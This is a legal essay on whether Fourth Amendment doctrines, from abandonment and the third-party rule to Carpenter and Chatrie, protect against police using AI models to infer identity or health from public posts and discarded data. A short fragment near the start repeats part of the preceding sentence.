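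The Colorado Court of Appeals followed the same pattern in *People v. Anderson* (2026). A contractor working for investigators took a soda can from a shared dumpster at Anderson's apartment complex, and the DNA on it matched evidence from a 1981 murder. Anderson argued that the police can analyse DNA but the public cannot. He relied on a Supreme Court case in which officers had used a thermal camera to learn what was happening inside a house. The majority replied that the homeowner in that case still had a privacy interest in his house, whereas Anderson had none in his rubbish.

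The judges also relied on a Colorado rule that lets a court order a suspect to give a saliva sample on less evidence than a search warrant requires. Because the state's supreme court had upheld that rule, the judges reasoned that testing a can could not require a warrant. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because the rule still requires a judge's order and no judge had approved the test on the can.

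in the opinion, because the rule still requires a judge's order, and no judge had approved the test on the can.

Anderson compared his DNA to a phone, which the police generally need a warrant to search even after they have lawfully seized it. The majority accepted that DNA can reveal as much as a phone or more, but held that the comparison fails when the police use DNA only to identify someone. Judge Kuhn agreed because the government had used the DNA "as a fingerprint, not as a cell phone". He added that artificial intelligence will let analysts learn more and more from ever smaller samples, and that people have no meaningful choice about leaving DNA behind. In Minnesota's *State v. Carbo* (2024), which the Colorado judges quote, Justice Procaccini had similarly written that in public places "we simply cannot help but shed our DNA". Judge Schutz, dissenting in part, would have required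 a warrant under Colorado's constitution to test the DNA, but not to take the can.

The Iowa and Colorado courts both left open whether the police may test abandoned DNA for health information without a warrant. Under a strict view of abandonment, a person who leaves a straw on a table gives up everything that anyone could extract from it, and a test for cancer risk would need no more justification than a test for identity. Neither court was willing to go that far, so in practice they consider what the police learn as well as what the person left behind.

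The distinction between identity and intimate facts strengthens Ruth's claim to protection for her pregnancy, because both courts set that kind of health information apart. It weakens her claim for her name, because models can sometimes recognise an author from a single text, and a prosecutor could call writing style a kind of fingerprint. But the tests on Burns and Anderson showed only whether each suspect's DNA matched a sample from a crime scene. Putting a name to a forum account connects a person to everything they have written there. Identification is therefore a much larger intrusion when the posts already reveal details such as their health, debts and marriage.

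### Posts, leaks and forgotten accounts

Posting is closer to publication than to abandonment. Ruth's posts have little in common with the contents of Abel's wastebasket, because she still has her account, can edit or delete what she wrote, and posted it for people to read.

That doesn't help her protect the words she published, which the public exposure rule probably lets the police read. But someone who publishes three extracts from a diary hasn't given up the other pages, as she would have by throwing the diary away. So if Ruth published her words but didn't abandon them, the government needs some other argument to reach what she left out.

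A government lawyer might answer that the straw is a better comparison than the diary. The text Ruth published contains her word for a bread roll, just as the straw contained Burns's DNA, and she may not know that the word points to her home town. Joh's objection also applies here, since nobody can write without leaving traces of where they come from. The objection is weaker for posts than for DNA, though, because people can avoid posting on forums but can't avoid shedding DNA.

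Losing data is even further from abandoning it. Hunt dropped his phone himself, but when a hospital leaks its records, the patients have said and done nothing that shows an intent to give them up. The government might point out, as it did with Hunt, that they never got the data back. Two earlier cases that Judge Rosenbaum describes in her Eleventh Circuit dissent show when that argument works. In *Sparks*, the owners of a phone left it in a shop, arranged to collect it, then stopped trying, claimed on their insurance and bought another. In *Green*, a man left his phone with the police for four years after they had cleared it for release. The courts found abandonment in both cases, but these owners could have recovered their phones with reasonable effort, whereas the patients can't recover a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

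Old accounts are a harder case. Suppose Ruth does not log in to the forum for ten years. Her inaction resembles Green's, and a court might find that she had abandoned the account. Under the approach in *Hunt*, the court would still have to consider whether she meant to give up the private messages in it. If she just forgot the account, that seems closer to losing a house key than to selling a house with the hard drives inside.

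Some of this awkwardness comes from applying a property rule to information. Pollack and Tokson argue in *Decentering Property in Fourth Amendment Law* (2025) that property concepts offer little protection for digital data and that governments can reshape property rights to make surveillance easier. Iowa provides an example. In 2021 the Iowa Supreme Court required a warrant to search rubbish bags at the kerb, relying partly on a local ordinance that let only licensed collectors take them. The legislature responded with a statute that declared such rubbish abandoned property and overrode conflicting ordinances. A legislature could presumably try the same with dormant accounts.

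### Can a person give up data and keep the inference?

Ruth's lawyer could try to extend *Hunt* by arguing that, if giving up a device does not automatically give up its data, giving up data may not automatically give up what someone can infer from it. Courts would then consider separately whether Ruth meant to release her words, her name and her pregnancy. She plainly meant to release the words, but her pseudonym is an objective sign that she meant to keep her name private. She said nothing either way about the pregnancy. Her silence should count in her favour, because the court in *Hunt* refused to find abandonment where the record did not support an inference that Hunt intended it.

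The DNA cases give this argument some support, since they treat an object, the DNA on it and the facts a laboratory can extract as potentially different things. They also show how the police might be allowed to use abandoned material for one purpose but need a warrant for another.

One objection is that an inference is not stored anywhere, whereas Hunt's messages were already on his phone before the agents opened it. Ruth's posts are already public, so they have no unopened content. DNA falls somewhere in between, because a genetic predisposition is physically present in the sample.

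The more serious objection is that the argument would destroy the abandonment doctrine. Almost nobody who leaves evidence behind intends the police to draw the right conclusion from it. The people who put out the bags in *Greenwood* did not mean to reveal their drug use, and Burns did not mean to connect himself with a murder. If the police needed a sign that the owner had meant to give up what could be inferred from an object as well as the object itself, they would need a warrant to infer anything from a discarded cigarette end. Detectives have always drawn inferences from what people leave behind, and nothing in *Hunt* suggests that the judges wanted to stop them.

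This objection defeats a rule based on intent alone, but not one that protects certain kinds of inference, such as those about health, whatever the person meant to give up. The Iowa and Colorado courts left room for such a rule. Colorado's supreme court had gone further in *People v. Sporleder* (1983), which Judge Schutz relies on in his Colorado Court of Appeals dissent. The supreme court held that the state constitution protects the numbers a person dials from home, partly because they can yield "inferential knowledge of the content of the conversation itself". The caller had not published those numbers on a forum, so the case doesn't settle Ruth's. But the court protected data partly because of what the government could infer from it, without asking whether the caller had meant to reveal that information.

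## Does sharing data with a company or the public give up privacy in it?

Colorado's protection for dialled numbers departed from federal law. Four years earlier, in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that callers have no Fourth Amendment privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, covers far more of ordinary life than abandonment does, since almost everyone gives data to banks, phone companies and websites, while few people throw it away.

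### From informers to bank records

The doctrine grew out of cases about false friends. Kerr recounts that the defendant in *On Lee v. United States* (1952) made incriminating remarks to a friend who was wearing a hidden microphone. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the president of the Teamsters union confided in a colleague who was secretly working for the police. The Court ruled against both men, and held in *Hoffa* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that the person he confides in will keep quiet. *United States v. White* (1971) retained this rule after *Katz*. Justice White wrote that people who contemplate crimes must realise that their companions may report them, and that if a man has no doubts about his companions, "the risk is his".

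In the 1970s the Court extended the rule to information shared with companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), prosecutors subpoenaed Miller's records from his banks to prove that he had set up an illegal still. His cheques had paid for a van, radio equipment, sheet metal and metal pipe. The Court denied him protection because the cheques were ordinary business documents, not private letters, and because he had given the information to the banks voluntarily. It wrote that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the other person will pass the information to the government.

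In *Smith*, a robbery victim received anonymous phone calls after the crime. The police asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from the home of a suspect, Smith, and the record showed that he was the caller. The Court held that this was not a search, because Smith had "exposed" the numbers to the company's equipment. The Court did not think it mattered that a machine had replaced the operator who used to connect calls by hand.

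The courts in these cases reasoned that when a person knowingly gives information to someone else, the recipient might pass it on, even if they promised not to or received it for a limited purpose. On this reasoning, the person cannot reasonably expect the information to be kept from the government, so the government does not conduct a search when it gets the information from the recipient.

The word "risk" suggests that the recipient chooses to talk, as Hoffa's colleague did, but Miller's banks were answering subpoenas. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), investigators stole a bank executive's briefcase and copied the papers inside, and the Court still held that the customer had no protected interest in the bank's records. It is hard to see theft by the government as a risk people accept when they open an account. Even Kerr writes that "assumption of risk is a result rather than a rationale".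 A person bears the risk only if the Constitution does not protect the information, which is what the court is supposed to be deciding.

### Telling one person and telling everyone

The public exposure rule from *Katz* leads to the same result for a different reason. *A Third-Party Doctrine for Digital Metadata* (2020), a law review article, traces the two rules to separate groups of older cases. In one of the public exposure cases, a Coast Guard crew followed a suspected bootlegger 24 miles out to sea, shone a searchlight on his boat and saw cases of illegal alcohol on the deck. He had confided in nobody, but he lost because anyone passing could have seen the deck. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), which belongs to the other group, the defendant invited one buyer into his home for a drug sale, not knowing that the buyer was an undercover agent.

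The difference matters because police can look at publicly exposed information themselves, but when they rely on the third-party doctrine, they need to get the information from a person or company who may refuse, challenge the demand in court, or be subject to a statute that restricts what can be handed over.

Ruth's public posts fall under the public exposure rule. *People v. Harris* (2012), a New York case about an Occupy Wall Street protester, applied it to tweets. The judge compared a public tweet to something shouted out of a window, and held that the protester had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his public tweets. Because the prosecutors wanted the tweets from Twitter, the Stored Communications Act also applied, and the judge required a warrant for the most recent ones.

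If Ruth had shown her posts only to friends, her case would be more like *Hoffa*. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), a defendant's Facebook friend who was cooperating with the government gave investigators access to posts that strangers could not see. A federal judge in New York accepted that privacy settings can show an intention to keep posts private, but held that the defendant's expectation of privacy ended once he shared the posts with friends who were free to pass them on. The ruling allows the police to accept posts from a willing friend, but it does not establish that they may demand the same posts from Facebook without a warrant.

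### Searches and chatbots

People usually type search queries alone and do not mean anyone else to read them. Pennsylvania's highest court considered such queries in the case of a man who abducted a woman from a remote house and raped her in 2016. The state police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to identify anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address during the previous week. According to Donohue's dissent in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025), Google found fourteen matching IP addresses, one of which led to Kurtz.

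Justice Wecht's lead opinion in *Kurtz* (2025) concluded that the average user of a search engine has no expectation of privacy in the records of unprotected searches. That reasoning had at most three of the court's seven votes, so it is not binding precedent, although a lower appeals court had reached the same conclusion in 2023. Todd's concurrence, which two other justices joined, upheld the warrant because the police had shown probable cause, and did not decide whether they had needed one. Mundy, one of those two, wrote separately that she would agree with Wecht about privacy if the case required an answer, but that it did not. Donohue dissented. Colorado's supreme court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v. Seymour* (2023), holding that its state constitution protects a person's search history.

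The law on chatbots is even less settled. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their conversations, though investigators had already used them in cases of arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation. On a broad reading of *Miller*, someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has told the company that runs it. Users cannot easily reply that only a machine read the question, because the Court rejected a similar argument in *Smith*. They have a better argument in *Katz*, which protects what callers say on the phone. But a phone company only carries those words to someone else, while a chatbot company's own system receives the message and answers it.

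The police may be getting warrants for chatbot data anyway, because the Stored Communications Act requires one for some kinds of data. In September 2025, federal investigators were looking for a child exploitation suspect they knew only by username. He had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors used that question to get a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who typed it.

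### Kerr's case for the doctrine

Kerr acknowledges that the third-party doctrine has a great many critics. More than a dozen state supreme courts have rejected it, in whole or in part, under their own constitutions. He starts his defence of it with how police investigate crimes. They usually begin with little more than a suspicion, and they build the probable cause needed for a warrant by watching what they can observe without one. This worked because most criminals had to go outside at some point. A stalker had to travel to the victim's street, and a bootlegger had to go to a shop and pay cash for supplies such as pipe.

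Phones and banks let people do these things from home. Kerr calls this a substitution effect, because a hidden transaction replaces a public act. If the Fourth Amendment also protected the records of that transaction, the police would need probable cause to look at any part of the crime, but couldn't get it without first looking at some part. Careful criminals would benefit most. The doctrine roughly restores the old balance by letting the police learn from the phone company what they would once have learned by following Smith's car.

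Kerr thinks the contents of phone calls should stay protected even though they pass through a company, but the numbers dialed should not. His reason is that before telephones, an officer in the street could see one person visit another but could not hear what they said indoors.

Kerr's other main argument is that the third-party doctrine makes the law clear. Courts usually exclude evidence from an unlawful search, so officers need to know in advance whether a planned step counts as a search. Under the doctrine, that depends on where the information is now, which they can know, and not on how it got there. Kerr imagines a prosecutor who reads an anonymous blog comment about a senator depositing a $50,000 cheque from a lobbyist. The commenter might be the bank teller, a customer who overheard the senator, a robber who broke into the bank's files, the lobbyist, or the senator. If the senator's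 rights depended on who wrote the comment, the prosecutor could not tell whether a subpoena to the commenter was lawful until after using it. Kerr adds that most critics have not said what should replace the doctrine, and that one of the few who did proposed a test with nine factors.

He also argues that people have other protections, including privacy statutes, legal privileges and the right of companies to resist demands for their own records.

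### Is disclosure a free choice?

Murphy (2009), in *The Case Against the Case for Third-Party Doctrine*, doubts the substitution effect is large enough to justify the rule. Many of the more than 14 million arrests in the United States in 2007 were for offences such as drunk driving, assault and disorderly conduct, which nobody can commit through a bank or a phone company. Criminals who use such companies leave records that make them easier to convict. Murphy thinks Smith would have been safer sending his threats by post. She also thinks the police could have got a warrant for his phone records, because they had a description of the robber and his car, and the same car had driven slowly past the victim's house.

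She points out that a rule requiring a warrant for all information held by third parties would be just as clear. As for the senator, police normally ask informants how they know something to judge whether it is true. A grand jury could still use subpoenas, which the Fourth Amendment hardly limits.

These replies weaken Kerr's argument more for ordinary crime than for online fraud or images of child abuse, and Murphy accepts that stronger protection would make such crimes harder to investigate. But the substitution argument also fits search engines poorly. In 1970, someone who wanted to read about a disease could open an encyclopedia at home, where no officer was watching. Looking it up on Google creates a record at a company. Here the technology exposes a private act instead of hiding a public one, which by Kerr's own reasoning should count in favour of protection.

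Another criticism goes back to Justice Marshall's dissent in *Smith*. He wrote that privacy is not "a discrete commodity, possessed absolutely or not at all", so a person who tells a bank something for a limited purpose has not disclosed it to everyone. Murphy illustrates this with the phone operator, who could see the number Smith dialled when nobody else in the neighbourhood could. If the Court had treated the police like any ordinary person, they would not have had access to the number. Instead, the Court treated them as if they had access to whatever any person could see.

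Marshall also thought it "idle" to speak of accepting risks when people have no realistic alternative. Justice Sotomayor took up this point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker on a car. Writing only for herself, she suggested that the Court might have to reconsider the doctrine because people now reveal a great deal to companies through everyday tasks such as buying groceries or medicine. The Court began limiting the doctrine for phone location records in 2018.

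Pennsylvania's judges disagree about what counts as a choice. In *Commonwealth v. DeJohn* (1979), their court refused to follow *Miller* because having a bank account was "not entirely volitional" in modern life, even though people could still use cash. According to Donohue, Wecht thought that using Google was only a convenience because people can visit a library or phone a restaurant to book a table. She calls this a "fantasy" and asks how many households still own an encyclopedia. She seems right that the depositors in *DeJohn* would also have lost under Wecht's test.

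None of this helps Ruth much, because she could have complained about the tram to her sister instead of posting about it on a forum. Murphy tentatively suggests a sliding scale that gives medical disclosures the most protection, followed by banking and email, then things people share for comfort or convenience, and finally elective disclosures such as blogs and social networks. Ruth's forum posts would get the least protection and her clinic's records the most, although both reveal her pregnancy.

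### Repeating a fact and deducing another

Hoffa's colleague repeated what Hoffa had told him, and the phone company reported the numbers Smith had dialled. Neither case required the Court to decide whether someone who accepts the risk that a listener will repeat one fact also accepts the risk that the listener will infer a different one.

The government could argue that the Court has long accepted such inferences. Miller told his bank about payments but not about a still. The payments mattered only because a jury could infer from a purchase of sheet metal and pipe that he had one.

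Ruth could answer by citing *Lewis*, the case of the undercover drug buyer. The Court stressed that the agent saw, heard and took only what the man who invited him in had "contemplated, and in fact intended". It contrasted this with *Gouled v. United States* (1921), in which an informant was invited into a suspect's office, then secretly searched it and took some papers. That was a violation because the suspect had let the man in but had not shown him the papers. Ruth likewise showed strangers her posts but not her medical condition. The comparison is imperfect because the informant took papers that were out of sight, while a model works only with words that Ruth published.

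Kerr sees the doctrine as a form of consent. He argues that consent is valid even if the recipient lies about what they will do with the information, as long as the person knows they are disclosing it. On this view, the disagreement is about what Ruth knowingly disclosed. Her consent covers the deduction of her pregnancy if the deduction is something a reader does with her posts, but not if the pregnancy is a separate piece of information that she did not know she was disclosing.

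The first description seems more natural when the deduction is short. Ruth might have expected a midwife to guess that she was pregnant, but she had much less reason to expect someone to work out her name from scattered clues. On this approach, her name has a stronger claim to protection than her pregnancy, which is the reverse of what the DNA cases suggest.

But if protection depends on what people expect, they lose it as they learn what models can deduce. Kerr describes a similar change with caller ID. People presumably thought of the number they were calling from as private until phones began to display it. If the same happens with models, everyone who posts after reading about deanonymisation will have accepted the risk of it. Marshall's objection avoids this problem because it depends on whether people have a realistic alternative, not on how much they know.

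Kerr's argument about substitution may help Ruth more than his argument about consent, though his article does not discuss inference by models. He wants the Fourth Amendment to stay neutral as technology changes, so it should also "protect that which technology exposes". An officer in 1970 could have overheard Ruth complaining in a café, but he could not have remembered every complaint she made over several months, compared them with those of everyone else in the city and worked out who she was. Justice Harlan had similarly argued in his dissent in *White* that people who talk freely rely on a small audience that will probably overlook or forget what they said, and that a recording takes that away. Practical obscurity used to give people on public forums similar protection.

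*A Third-Party Doctrine for Digital Metadata* proposes a test that directly accounts for deductions. A court would first consider how reliably someone can derive sensitive facts from a type of data, and how detailed and extensive the data is. It would then weigh this against how far disclosure reduces the person's privacy interest, which depends on whether they needed the service and could control what it collected. Better models would strengthen Ruth's case because they make deductions more reliable, but she might still lose because she did not need the forum and chose every word she posted. The test would offer more protection to someone whose bank or phone company holds years of automatically generated records.

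Any such test has to meet Kerr's point about clarity. Officers cannot know what a model will deduce before they run it, just as the prosecutor Kerr describes could not know who had written the comment. But they do know what they are asking, so a court could require a warrant to ask a model about a named person's health, whatever the model answers. This rule would not cover every case, because a model may identify someone without being asked to, as Ko and colleagues found.

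## Do Carpenter and Chatrie protect what a model infers?

The U.S. Supreme Court has twice refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie* (29 June 2026). These decisions protect people from inferences indirectly. If the police need a warrant to obtain records, they also need one before they can have a model infer anything from them. But the Court did not say in either decision that inferring something from data is a search when the police already hold the data or anyone can read it. Ruth's posts are public, so she would need a court to extend the reasoning behind the two decisions. That reasoning draws on older cases about scattered records, heat and cars.

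### Scattered records and a warm wall

The Supreme Court made practical obscurity a legal idea in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a freedom of information case. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court held that Medico had a privacy interest in the record even though much of the information in such records is public somewhere. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

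A model that turns months of forum posts into a profile of Ruth also produces a summary that nobody had before. But the case is weaker support for her than it seems, because the Court was interpreting a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what agencies must release. The Court did not limit what the FBI could compile. The file also listed only recorded events, so the Court did not have to consider inferred facts.

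Inference was central to *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the thermal camera case that Anderson later relied on in Colorado. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at home under lamps that give off a lot of heat. From a car across the street, they scanned the house with a thermal imager and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. Four dissenting Justices thought this wasn't a search, because the agents had only measured heat outside the house and drawn inferences from it. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". Using a device to learn about the inside of a home can still be a search when the police have to infer what is there from the device's readings.

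The majority did not rule that an inference can itself be a search. In a footnote, Scalia wrote that if the dissenters meant only that an inference is not a search, the majority agreed with them. The search was the measurement, and a model that reads public posts measures nothing inside anyone's home. The holding also covered only technology that is "not in general public use", and chatbots are widely used by the public.

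### The mosaic theory

In *Jones*, police tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by GPS for 28 days. The appeals court adopted what became known as the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many individually unprotected facts can itself be a search because together they reveal more. One of the court's examples closely resembles Ruth's situation. The court reasoned that a single visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that the same visit followed a few weeks later by one to a baby supply shop reveals more.

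The Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2012 because officers had physically attached the tracker to the car. But five Justices, in two opinions, also thought that tracking someone for that long invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Justice Alito reasoned that following a suspect for weeks had always been difficult and costly, so people did not expect the police to "secretly monitor and catalogue every single movement" of a car. Justice Sotomayor was more concerned with what the police could deduce. She would have asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn, "more or less at will", about their religious and political beliefs and their sexual habits.

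A GPS log contains none of those things, so Sotomayor was treating the deduction as part of the injury, which is the argument Ruth needs. Alito's reasoning also helps her, because someone who posted on a forum before chatbots existed could reasonably assume that no officer would read everything she had written.

It is hard to say when enough facts add up to a search. Kerr objected in a 2012 article that judges would have to decide how long the police may watch someone and which kinds of surveillance to count together. With forum posts, they would have to decide how many an officer may read. Even a low limit might not protect anyone, since the evidence for a model's guess usually comes from very few posts, as Khan and colleagues found.

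### What the Court protected in Carpenter

In Carpenter, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining even seven days of a phone's location records is a search. Phone companies log a phone's approximate location each time it connects to a nearby antenna. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained these records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, using court orders under the Stored Communications Act rather than a warrant. One company supplied 127 days of records, and a judge ordered another to supply seven. The records gave about 101 locations a day, each accurate only to an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

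Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons. Location records provide "an intimate window into a person's life", because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. The records are comprehensive, because companies keep them on everyone, not just suspects. They are cheap to consult, and they let the police trace where someone went before anyone suspected them of anything. And people do not really share them voluntarily, because modern life requires a phone, which creates the records automatically.

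The government argued that the records were too imprecise to show where Carpenter was without further inference. Roberts answered with Scalia's line from *Kyllo*, and noted that the police could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements. So the Court considered what the police could deduce when it decided how private the records were. But it held that the search took place when the government obtained the records from the phone companies.

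Roberts called the decision narrow. The Court kept the rules from *Miller* and *Smith* for bank records and dialled numbers, and did not decide whether the police could get less than a week of location data without a warrant.

### Two hours in Chatrie

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but the robber had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached. They got a geofence warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied data, without names, on 19 users who were there during a one-hour period. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the 150-metre radius. The police then picked three of the nine, and Google named them, including Okello Chatrie.

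The data came from Location History, a Google service that records a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and can show which floor of a building the phone is on. Justice Kagan, writing for five Justices, found that every reason the U.S. Supreme Court had given in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to these records. She added that people regard Location History, unlike a phone company's logs, as their own. They use it as a journal of where they have been, much as they use the emails, photographs and calendars also stored on Google's servers.

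The police in *Chatrie* started with unnamed users and then tried to identify them, as someone deanonymising a forum would. Kagan did not suggest that the first step was any less of a search because the users were unnamed, which is mildly encouraging for people who post under pseudonyms.

The government mainly argued that two hours of data is too little to matter. It pointed out that a stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan replied that people reasonably expect even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer to stay private. She also denied that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far". The agents in *Katz* had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. The police can also choose their two hours from a complete record of someone's life, so the time limit does little to restrain them.

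The government also relied on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Court found no search when officers used a beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. Kagan answered that the beeper was rudimentary and that the car had been in plain view on public roads, while phones also go indoors. At the hearing, the government conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan rejected that distinction because officers can't know in advance what they will learn, and wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds".

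The other argument was that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, which only about a third of Google account holders had done. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, had supported the government on this point, arguing that *Carpenter* did not apply to a service that people opt into and that had not greatly increased the government's investigative powers. Kagan observed that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn the service on, often warning that their devices will not "work correctly" otherwise, without saying how often or how precisely it will record their location. The government had said that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders used the service. Kagan thought that neither users nor the police could work with a rule that depended on such figures.

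She also thought the argument would apply too broadly, because people opt into nearly everything they do on a phone, including sending an email. They do not give up private information to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

That sentence may matter more for AI than anything in the opinion about location. Asking a chatbot about a symptom is ordinary phone use, and a user might well regard the conversation as their own. *Chatrie* therefore strengthens the case for protecting chatbot conversations. It also weakens Justice Wecht's argument in Pennsylvania that people lose their privacy in search queries because using Google is a convenience. EFF expects the decision to reach well beyond location data, but the holding covers only phone location records.

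### Property, bank records and the dissents

Justice Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote in the six-to-three decision, but he relied on property instead of expectations of privacy. He concluded that Location History was one of Chatrie's "effects", because Google's own terms called it "your" information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to keep others out. Several states also treat computer data as property by statute. In his view, a person who leaves data with Google doesn't give it up, just as a person who hands car keys to a valet doesn't give up the car. Ruth's private messages would probably have a strong claim to protection under this test. Her public posts would have a weaker one because, although she can still edit and delete them, she has given up the power to exclude people, which Gorsuch treats as the most important part of ownership.

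Justice Alito objected in dissent that the majority had abandoned every limit in *Carpenter* without explaining why *Miller* survives. Card payments can show which churches and parties people donate to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, yet police can get them from a bank without a warrant. He asked what would now happen to records of Amazon purchases and Google searches, and noted that a single company may hold several of these kinds of data and combine them. The majority did not really answer him. The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model can infer a pregnancy from shopping as easily as from trips to a clinic, protecting only the trips makes little sense.

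Only two of the three dissenters, Justices Alito and Barrett, thought there had been no search. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have decided the question. Alito argued there that the evidence would probably be admissible anyway, because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025, and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

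The decision did not settle whether the warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held at least its second and third steps invalid because the police could choose whose movements and names to get without returning to a judge.

### Location records and posts compared

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government. If the police scrape the data and run the model, some of the reasons in *Carpenter* apply more strongly than others.

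| | Phone location records | Scraping posts to train a model | Running a model on one person's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How revealing? | Show visits to homes, clinics and political offices | Reveals little about any one person until someone runs the model | Can reveal health, home town or a name, with errors |
| How comprehensive? | Cover nearly everyone with a phone, all day | Covers a vast number of people, but only what they posted | Covers whatever one person has written |
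| How cheap? | One request to a company | Costly overall, but very cheap per person | Often a few dollars or less |
| How retrospective? | Go back as far as the company keeps them | Can reach years back and preserve posts that people later delete | Goes back as far as copies of the posts survive |
| How voluntary? | Automatic, or switched on after repeated prompts | People chose to post, but rarely in order to train a model | The person chose the words, but not the deduction |

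Running a model on Ruth's posts is fairly similar to phone tracking in cost and in reach into the past. An officer who first hears of her today can have a model read what she wrote ten years ago, when nobody had any reason to watch her. But her posts are a less complete record. A phone records its owner's movements automatically, while a forum contains only what people chose to write about, and a model has to guess the rest.

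Scraping resembles the phone companies' logs in covering everyone, suspect or not, but it doesn't give an officer a file on Ruth. A court that treated the scraping as the search would protect everyone on the forum from whatever the police might later do with the posts. If it instead treated running the model as the search, the police could keep the posts but would need a warrant to ask the model certain questions about her.

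Posts differ most from location records in how voluntarily they are shared. Kagan distinguished Location History from information that people share because they want someone else to "see or use" it, and Ruth wanted people to see her posts. It doesn't help her much that posting is an ordinary use of a phone, because Kagan was discussing private information that a company holds for its users, and Ruth published hers.

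Ruth has two replies. First, Kagan wrote "see or use", and Ruth wanted readers to sympathise about the tram, not to use her posts to identify her. Second, the driver in *Jones* also showed his movements to everyone on the road, and five Justices still thought he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of them. The second reply is stronger because it comes from a case about public conduct. But Ruth could have kept her complaints to herself, whereas a driver can't avoid being visible. A court that cares about free choice, as the majorities in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* did, could easily distinguish her case from *Jones* on that ground.

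### Does it matter what the police deduce?

In *Carpenter*, the Court protected location records largely because they reveal so much. That reasoning favours protection against models, because they make almost any data more revealing. But Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that a search does not depend on what it finds, and quoted an older case in which the Court said a search "is good or bad when it starts". If so, perhaps what the police deduce doesn't matter either. A government lawyer could argue that if downloading Ruth's posts was not a search, nothing the police later worked out from them could make it one.

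This takes Kagan's sentence out of context. She was answering the government's claim that it needed no warrant because the data happened to show nothing intimate. She considered what the technology could reveal, before anyone knew the results. A judge could likewise consider, before the police run a model, whether their question could expose someone's health or identity. On this reading, the Iowa court should have considered whether the test on Burns's straw could have shown more, instead of reassuring him by pointing to how little it had shown.

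Ruth would still have to identify a police act that intrudes on something of hers. The police pointed a thermal imager at a house in *Kyllo* and made Google hand over records in *Chatrie*. Running a model on text already on a police computer looks more like thinking about evidence, and the *Kyllo* majority agreed that an inference alone is not a search.

Her best answer is that a model can be an instrument as well as a reasoner. A thermal imager turns heat that nobody can see into a picture. A model that names the author of an anonymous review, as in Desai and colleagues' tests, relies on patterns of style and subject that few readers would notice. The comparison is plausible when a model does something no patient human reader could do. It is much weaker for Ruth's pregnancy, because a midwife could have deduced it from the thread.

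*Chatrie* also makes the mosaic theory harder to defend, even though Kagan relied on *Jones*. In rejecting a time limit, she asked whether a search would begin at two hours, six hours or a day, and whether the clock would restart after a break. Anyone who says that an officer may read one of Ruth's posts but not a thousand has to answer similar questions. Kagan avoided them by protecting phone location records from the first reading. That doesn't work for public posts, because hardly anyone would say that an officer needs a warrant to read one tweet. So Ruth needs the mosaic theory more than Chatrie did, and *Chatrie* supports it less than *Carpenter* does.

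### Planes, licence plates and pole cameras

Lower courts have had to decide how far *Carpenter* applies to what people do in public. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a programme that used planes to film a huge area of Baltimore for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, and analysts had to combine the images with other information, such as footage from street cameras, to identify them. The court still held that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, because a few points in someone's movements are usually enough to identify them, and the recordings could then reveal their habits and associations.

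*Leaders* is probably the strongest precedent for someone in Ruth's position. The data was public, it named nobody, and the court took account of what the police could deduce from it. The main objection to applying it to posts is that the police made the recordings themselves, of people who could not avoid going outdoors, whereas Ruth chose to write and publish her posts. *Leaders* therefore seems more useful against an agency that copies every forum in the country in case it needs them than against an officer who reads one thread.

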